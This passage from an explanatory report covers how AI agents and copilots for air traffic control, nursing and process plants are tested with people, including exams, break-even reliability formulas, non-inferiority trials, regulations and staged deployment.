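| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Both agents failed, and Hawk still failed on safety after its developers had used the examiners' comments to improve it. The assessors' comments on both agents recorded no loss of separation, which occurs when two aircraft are less than five nautical miles apart horizontally and less than 1,000 feet apart vertically. Both agents would therefore have had perfect safety scores if only separation losses had been counted. But trainees must also give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly. The assessors found six cases in which Hawk failed to ensure this, along with one unsafe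 instruction.

Hawk's improvement is encouraging, but the second exam was a weaker test than the first. Carvell and colleagues describe only one set of three exam exercises, so Hawk probably repeated them in August, after its developers had read detailed comments on them. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to new traffic. Testing Hawk on new exercises would show whether it does.

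The grades also depend somewhat on who gives them. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 replayed runs, some by trainees and some by agents. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.59, well above chance, and the instructors were about as consistent for agents as for people. The researchers call the agreement strong, but at that level a single instructor's grade is still a rough measure. Averaging three instructors' grades would raise the reliability to about 0.8, by a standard formula. The correlation also doesn't show whether instructors as a group grade software more strictly than people.

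In CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, NATS researcher Richard Cannon gives a further reason for one agent's failure. The team had limited how far ahead the agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam in real time, and its long-term planning suffered. Cannon considers the design sound and blames limited processing power. That diagnosis is useful to the developers, but a controller can only use a plan that is ready when the aircraft arrives, so the failure should count until faster code fixes it.

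### Is an exam for people valid for an AI?

The exam's main advantage is that it tests the job itself. Controllers, instructors and the regulator already know what its grades mean, and the written reports gave the developers specific faults to correct. The exam also defines safety more strictly than most automatic scores would.

But a pass would be less informative for an agent than for a trainee. Instructors have watched the trainee work for months, written and oral exams test other knowledge, and the trainee must complete much more training before getting a licence. Instructors can also reasonably expect a trainee who handles three exercises well to cope with a slightly different one. A rule-based agent may handle the same three perfectly and fail when two aircraft do something its designers never considered.

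Three exercises also last only 90 minutes in total. If an agent made a dangerous error once every 100 hours on average (an invented rate), the exam would have about a 1.5% chance of revealing it. Software can run for thousands of simulated hours, but instructors can't watch them all. Automatic checks could select the runs in which aircraft came closest together or the agent gave the most unusual instructions. Instructors could then grade those runs, along with a random sample in case the checks miss something.

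Agents could also be tested on real traffic. Aerospace America describes a plan to give a Bluebird agent live information about aircraft in 2026. Such a test puts nobody at risk if controllers keep directing the aircraft. But if the agent would have turned an aircraft that the controller left alone, the researchers can't learn from the real traffic what that turn would have led to. They would have to continue from that point in the simulator.

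A safe solution may also lose marks in the exam because it looks unfamiliar. Falcon scored lower than Hawk for controlling partly because it chose highly optimised paths over the orderly techniques that trainees learn. The lower score might be unfair if Falcon worked alone, but if a controller had to supervise it or take over, an orderly technique would be safer because the controller could understand the agent's plan.

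A human-AI team therefore needs its own exam, and Bluebird already has most of what that exam would require. Controllers could work through matched exercises with and without an agent's suggestions, and instructors could grade the replays without knowing which exercises had used the agent. In some exercises, the agent would suggest an instruction that keeps two aircraft apart only if the wind doesn't change. In others, the agent would stop working halfway through, and examiners would time how long the controller took to regain a safe plan for every aircraft.

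## Turning results into design changes and a deployment decision

A finished experiment gives the team a success rate for each arm and logs that show where operators lost time or made mistakes. The team uses the logs mainly to choose design changes, and the success rates to help decide whether to install the copilot. The rates help with that decision only if the analyst separates trials where the copilot's advice was right from those where it was wrong, because an average over both can hide serious harm.

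### Results at each level of advice

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes *joint activity testing*, a method built on this separation. People work through increasingly challenging cases with and without an AI, which performs well on some cases, is mediocre on others and is badly wrong on the rest. The researchers then report the AI's effect at each of these levels.

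In their latest study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed 10 past intensive-care cases. They worked without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with annotations highlighting the relevant vital signs, or with both. They rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10, and their performance counted as better when they gave higher ratings to real emergencies and lower ratings to other patients.

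Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A loss of more than 100% is possible if performance is the gap between the ratings for emergencies and those for other patients. For example, if unaided nurses gave hypothetical average ratings of 8 for emergencies and 4 for the others, a 120% loss would turn that gap of 4 into −0.8. They would then worry more about the patients who were safe than about the emergencies.

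The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that unaided nurses found easy, yet nurses using it did not catch its mistakes on those cases. Morey and colleagues report that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Nearly all the participants were students, they judged records rather than a deteriorating patient in front of them, and only a few of the 10 cases were at each extreme. The exact percentages may not carry over to a control room, but the lopsided pattern is worth looking for there.

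Morey and colleagues recommend testing an AI together with the people who will use it. Tests should cover cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails, and evaluators should judge each kind separately. Because every test misses some faults, evaluators should also find out whether people can recognise and recover from failures nobody anticipated, rather than rely on fixing the faults a test reveals. For a diagnostic copilot, the cases where it struggles would include alarm floods in which it lists the true cause second, at 30%, below a wrong cause at 50%. A trial with only right and wrong advice would omit these cases.

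### Matching the change to the result

When operators become faster but no more accurate, the team should check whether accuracy had room to improve. In the first formaldehyde scenario it had little, because nearly everyone already succeeded. Where operators still make many mistakes, as in the Early Warning experiment, the copilot may be delivering information sooner without helping them tell one cause from another. One remedy is to show the readings that distinguish the most likely causes. For the stuck cooling valve, the panel could show the low coolant flow beside the flow the controller called for.

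The nursing study only partly supports this idea. Annotations alone helped and harmed performance in the same way as predictions, but to a lesser degree, and adding annotations to predictions made no significant difference. Evidence may therefore work better without a diagnosis than with one. The retest should compare evidence alone, a diagnosis alone and both together, with accuracy as the primary outcome, and include trials in which the AI highlights the wrong readings.

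If a copilot helps when it is right but does harm when it is wrong, its design should be changed to make operators think before they accept its advice. For example, it could withhold its advice until the operator has named a likely cause. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs on 199 people making choices about food with an AI's help. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked them less. The experiment did not include emergencies such as an imminent reactor trip. A 30-second wait would use about 6% of an eight-minute limit, and there is no time to wait during a take-off.

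Training is another option, and the method seems to matter. In the AutoCAMS experiments, students who had seen the aid make an early mistake followed its later wrong diagnosis much less often, whereas telling airline crews about automation bias had no measurable effect. Operators should therefore experience a wrong diagnosis in the simulator, preferably one that their own copilot has produced. The retest must use errors they have not seen, because otherwise a good result may show only that they remember one mistake. It must also repeat the trials with correct advice, because operators who had learned to reject everything would do well when the advice was wrong.

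If a copilot helps operators with simple faults but not with alarm floods, the team can run the AI alone on a flood scenario to see whether they should improve its advice or the way operators receive it.

*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that some participants in the formaldehyde experiment did not notice the AI's suggestion straight away, and some skipped steps in it. Others tried to follow the suggestion and the written procedure at the same time, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. A team could avoid this problem by marking the AI's recommended steps inside the procedure, so that the operator has one list to follow.

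Alarm design should come before changes to the AI, because colouring alarms by priority brought the clearest improvement in that flood. Participants with white alarms chose which one to deal with by trial and error. But no participant in the flood, even with coloured alarms, dealt with the reactor alarm alone, although the supervisor had told them to concentrate on it. Hiding minor alarms for a few minutes might work better than another instruction to ignore them, though it could also hide a second fault. The retest should use an equally severe flood, put the improved alarms in every arm, and add a second fault to some runs if the new display hides any alarms.

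Any design change can introduce a new fault. In the formaldehyde simulator, one participant pressed the emergency shutdown button by mistake because another button had the same colours. The researchers made the emergency button blue, but another participant then pressed it while trying to close a window, because the "Close" button was also blue. The researchers would have missed this error if they had checked only for the original mistake when retesting.

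### Break-even reliability

Suppose the redesigned copilot still helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong. Whether operators are better off with it then depends on how often it is right. Let b be their success rate unaided, c their rate with right advice, w their rate with wrong advice, and r the share of floods in which the advice is right. With the AI, they succeed in this share of floods:

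r × c + (1 − r) × w

Setting this equal to b and solving for r gives the break-even reliability:

r* = (b − w) ÷ (c − w)

With invented rates of b = 0.70, c = 0.90 and w = 0.40, r* is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60, so a copilot raises the number of successes if it is right in more than 60% of floods. If c is no higher than b, the copilot has no benefit to offset its errors.

The unaided rate should come from the arm with better alarms and no AI. If better alarms alone raised b to 0.80 and left c and w unchanged, break-even would rise to 80%. A supplier who used the old interface as the baseline would be holding the copilot to a lower standard.

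Counting successes treats every failure as equally bad. An operator who finds no cause may leave the plant to trip safely, while one who acts on a wrong diagnosis may make things worse. If a failure after wrong advice costs k times as much as any other failure, the expected costs with and without the AI are equal when

r × (1 − c) + (1 − r) × k × (1 − w) = 1 − b

which gives

r* = [k(1 − w) − (1 − b)] ÷ [k(1 − w) − (1 − c)]

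With k = 5 and the same success rates, r* is (3.0 − 0.3) ÷ (3.0 − 0.1), or about 93%. A copilot that is right 85% of the time would pass comfortably by the first formula but fail by this one. The plant's hazard analysts should therefore choose k before anyone sees the results.

A small experiment leaves the plain break-even figure very uncertain. If the 40% success rate with wrong advice came from 8 successes in 20 trials, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 64%, and r* could be anywhere from 23% to 72%. With k at 5, the same interval gives 88% to 95%. The weighted figure varies much less here because wrong advice does a lot of harm at either end of the interval.

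A similar calculation appears in a simulation of nurses working with AI by Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*. In one version of the model, R is the chance that the nurse follows the AI, A is the AI's accuracy, and p is the nurse's own accuracy:

error = R × (1 − A) + (1 − R) × (1 − p)

This is lower than the nurse's unaided error, 1 − p, whenever A is greater than p. If nurses are equally likely to follow right and wrong advice, as assumed here, the AI helps only if it is more accurate than they are, however much they rely on it. The operators in the worked example break even when the AI is 60% accurate, below their own 70%, because they reject some of the bad advice. If a trial gives an r* at or above b, that therefore suggests operators are not telling good advice from bad.

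Tajima also estimates that an AI would have to be right at least 89% of the time to keep inexperienced nurses' errors on complex tasks below 10%. This estimate comes from a simpler version of the analysis, which assumes that nurses never err on their own. The data on reliance came from members of the public predicting the outcomes of speed dates, so plants can't use the 89% threshold and need to measure their own operators instead.

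The most important assumption behind r* is that the errors in the trial resemble the ones the copilot will make at work. Operators may catch 40% of the mistakes an experimenter invented but only 10% of those that come with a language model's fluent explanations. Replaying the copilot's own recorded errors makes the assumption more likely to hold. The formula also assumes that the faults the AI gets wrong are as hard as the others. If operators would solve only 45% of those faults unaided and solve 40% with wrong advice, the advice lowers their success rate by 5 points, not 30. And w may fall over the years if operators stop checking a reliable copilot.

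The same arithmetic shows what withholding advice could achieve. Suppose the copilot is right in 85 of 100 floods and k is 5. If an ordinary failure counts as 1, the weighted failure total per 100 floods is 53.5 with the copilot and 30 without it. Now suppose the copilot stays silent when its confidence is low, which removes 10 of its 15 wrong diagnoses and 10 of its 85 right ones. The total falls to 28.5, slightly better than with no copilot. This assumes that operators do as well during the 20 silent floods as they would with no AI. If they waited for an answer and their success rate in those floods fell from 70% to 60%, the total would be 30.5, slightly worse than with no copilot. Withholding advice therefore needs a retest that includes floods in which the copilot stays silent.

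### Acceptance criteria fixed in advance

A team that sets its pass criteria after seeing the results can nearly always choose ones the copilot meets. For nuclear control rooms, the NRC asks applicants to state the criterion for each measure beforehand, explain its basis, and specify whether the measure determines pass or fail or only helps diagnose problems. A criterion can come from an engineering requirement, the performance of an accepted existing system, the record of many earlier systems, or expert judgement. In a copilot trial, the hazard's time limit is an engineering requirement, and the better-alarms arm is the existing system. Workload and situation awareness belong among the diagnostic measures.

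The break-even formula can supply a pass mark for wrong advice. Rearranged, it gives the lowest acceptable success rate for a copilot of known reliability:

w ≥ 1 − [(1 − b) − r × (1 − c)] ÷ [k × (1 − r)]

If a copilot is right in 90% of floods, k = 5, and b and c keep their earlier values, operators given wrong advice must still succeed at least 58% of the time. The plant can therefore accept a drop of at most 12 percentage points from their unaided rate.

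The trial then has to show that the true loss is smaller than this. Finding no significant difference is not enough. In an invented trial with 60 operators in each arm, 42 succeed unaided and 36 succeed when given wrong advice. The difference of 10 points is not significant (p = 0.25), but its 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 7 points to a loss of 27. This copilot fails the *non-inferiority test* used in medical research, which a treatment passes only if the whole interval lies within the acceptable loss.

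Passing requires a large trial. If wrong advice did no harm and both arms succeeded 70% of the time, the team would need about 229 operators per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a 12-point drop in the success rate. Wrong advice usually does some harm, which would raise the number. Most plants can't recruit that many operators, so a single plant's trial can reject a dangerous copilot but can rarely prove that one is acceptable. A company in that position could pool results with other plants, or limit the copilot to hazards where a wrong diagnosis would do little harm.

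Some actions should have their own criterion, regardless of average results. If an operator bypasses an automatic trip because the copilot recommended it, the team should stop and find out why, even if the other 59 operators did well.

### What a trial cannot rule out

Perfect results also have limits. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of a perfect record is

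p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a copilot leads no operators into a dangerous action in 60 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 5%. A copilot that leads one operator in 50 into a dangerous action would still have about a 30% chance of completing those 60 trials without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

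The limit is higher when each person completes several trials. If 20 operators complete three each and results from the same person correlate at 0.3, the 60 trials provide as much information as about 38 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 8%.

Staging wrong advice in a simulator makes good use of scarce trials. If the copilot errs in 5% of floods, a team would need about 1,200 ordinary floods to see 60 errors. Suppose the plant has 10 floods a year and none of 60 operators took a dangerous action after wrong advice. The trial then puts an upper bound of about 5% on the chance that wrong advice leads to a dangerous action. That allows up to 10 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.025 such actions a year, or one every 40 years. This rate may be tolerable for a spoiled batch but is far too high for an explosion, so the plant still needs automatic protection that works whatever the copilot and the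 operator do.

### Binding rules and guidance

Few binding rules deal specifically with AI copilots. The main one is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Morey and colleagues complain that the article calls for human oversight without addressing how AI changes people's decisions. The criticism is fair, because a company might try to comply with a stop button and a warning in the manual. Wrong-advice trials would show whether operators can oversee the copilot as the article requires.

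The high-risk rules were originally due to start applying in August 2026. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates, which EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council approved in June:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure
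- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products as a safety component under other EU safety laws

The Act's high-risk category for infrastructure covers safety components in electricity, gas, heating and water supply, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. Use in a control room does not by itself make a copilot high-risk. A grid operator's copilot could fall within the category, while a refinery's might not, so the company needs legal advice on its particular product.

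In the United States, 14 CFR 25.1302 requires airliner manufacturers to show that trained crews can do their work safely with the equipment installed in the cockpit and, as far as practicable, manage the errors they can be expected to make. Regulation 25.1322 requires alerts to help the crew identify the problem and decide what to do. Neither mentions AI, but both would apply to an installed AI copilot. An assistant on a pilot's tablet is not installed equipment and falls under different rules.

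The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan rather than a rule, and a team can't use it as a pass mark. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, notes that it sets no dates for AI milestones. According to The Air Current, the roadmap has seven guiding principles, favours introducing AI in small steps, and treats AI as a tool rather than a person.

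Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has gone further, but its detailed AI requirements are still proposals. EASA says it published the first set in November 2025 in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that in September 2026 the agency still had to respond to public comments, and that a second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also released a draft of its latest guidance paper in June, extending its guidance to advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent.

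EASA classes software that supports a pilot's analysis or decision as Level 1, and software that also decides or acts automatically under human oversight as Level 2. In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) says that putting a human in the loop is not enough, and suggests asking applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. According to AVweb, Kairós Aeroespacial says of its cockpit decision aid that "The pilot remains the decision-maker." This statement about responsibility doesn't show that the pilot's role is realistic, because a manufacturer could say the same of an aid whose errors pilots never notice.

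The most detailed instructions for a trial come from the nuclear industry. *Integrated system validation* is a test of the complete control room, with its equipment, software, procedures and people, against performance criteria. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997), in *Integrated System Validation*, set out the method, and the third revision of NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing control-room designs, builds on it. The guide is not itself a regulation, but a company that departs from it should expect to explain why. Several of its criteria would improve a copilot trial in any industry:

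- People who had no part in the design run the validation.
- Participants are representative operators. They do not come from the design organisation, have not taken part in earlier evaluations, and are not hand-picked for their skill.
- Training continues until performance is stable, but does not rehearse the test scenarios.
- The tests cover the smallest permitted crew as well as the normal one.
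- Someone other than the original analyst checks the analysis.
- The designers resolve every pass/fail problem before the design is accepted, and normally evaluate the fix with the method that found the problem.

The NRC also asks applicants to allow a margin of error, because performance may vary more in the plant than in the test. If operators need to decide within eight minutes and the slowest crew takes seven minutes and 50 seconds, that crew has met the limit with a margin of only 10 seconds.

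The guide favours balancing scenarios across crews over assigning them at random, since randomisation removes bias only when there are many crews. This is sensible because a typical validation has only a handful. The guide calls for this kind of test when a modification changes operators' tasks or could degrade their performance, and allows applicants to skip it for minor changes. A copilot that names causes changes how operators diagnose problems, so a supplier would struggle to argue that the change is minor.

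### From the simulator to live use

A copilot that meets its criteria in the simulator is ready for a limited trial in the plant. Each later stage supplies evidence that the simulator could not:

| Stage | What the team learns | Reason to go back a stage |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | How operators perform with right, wrong and no advice | The copilot misses a criterion fixed in advance |
| Silent running | How often, and how soon, the AI is right on live data | Reliability is below break-even, or the errors are of a new kind |
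| Restricted use | How operators use the advice in real work | Operators act on wrong advice or stop checking |
| Wider use with monitoring | Whether habits, the plant or the AI's accuracy change | A measure crosses a limit set beforehand |

In *silent running*, the copilot receives live data and records its diagnoses, but operators do not see them. After each disturbance, engineers establish the true cause without looking at the copilot's answer, then compare the two. This gives a realistic estimate of r but takes a long time. If the copilot is right in 28 of 30 floods, its measured reliability is 93%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 99%. To show that it exceeds a break-even of 93%, it would have to be right in about 42 floods in a row. Smaller faults happen more often and provide more data, but they are probably easier for the copilot to diagnose.

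The recorded errors also show whether the wrong advice in the simulator was realistic. If the copilot mostly fails by naming a cause after the operator would have had to act, but the trial staged only confident early mistakes, the team should repeat the wrong-advice trials with late diagnoses. Silent running can't measure w because nobody sees the advice. It also can't show what would have happened if an operator had followed a recommendation that differed from the action taken.

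The copilot's screen should stay out of the control room during this stage. The NRC guide warns that inactive new displays beside the old ones add clutter, and that staff may use them by mistake. In a crisis, an operator might consult the copilot's diagnosis before anyone had approved the tool.

Restricted use should begin with faults where the copilot has clearly passed break-even and the hazard develops slowly. A plant might allow advice on pump and valve faults but block it for reactor temperature, and have an extra engineer present for the first few months. Keeping the old displays provides a backup if the copilot fails, but the NRC guide notes that the two systems may show different values for the same reading, and that colleagues who prefer different systems may work together less well. Everyone in the room should know which display takes priority.

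Before operators see the copilot's first live diagnosis, managers should decide what would make them switch it off. The rate at which operators agree with its advice is a poor signal, because when the copilot is rarely wrong, over-reliance barely changes that rate. Better signals include the share of needed checks that operators make before acting and the outcome of every diagnosis that turned out to be wrong. Recurrent simulator training can include two situations that are rare in live operation, with one alarm flood a year in which the copilot is wrong and another in which it is off. A falling success rate with the copilot off would suggest that operators are losing the skill to work without it.

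EASA's proposal for aviation includes similar monitoring. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. Certified systems could not learn in operation. Developers would train new versions offline and introduce them through a controlled, documented process. A plant can adopt the same rule now through a contract that bars the supplier from changing the model without notice. This matters most for copilots that run on a language model hosted by another company, which might otherwise replace the version the operators tested.

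After an update, the team should run the old and new versions on the same stored alarm floods and compare every diagnosis. If only a few diagnoses have changed, and the new errors resemble the old ones in content, timing and wording, the earlier results with operators probably still apply. Otherwise the team should repeat the trials in which operators receive wrong advice, even if the new version is more accurate. Suppose the old version is right in 90% of floods, and operators succeed 58% of the time when it is wrong. The new version is right in 95%, but its wrong advice is so persuasive that operators succeed only 10% of the time when they receive it. If operators succeed 90% of the time with right advice from either version, their overall success rate falls from 86.8% to 86.0%, even though the new version makes half as many errors.
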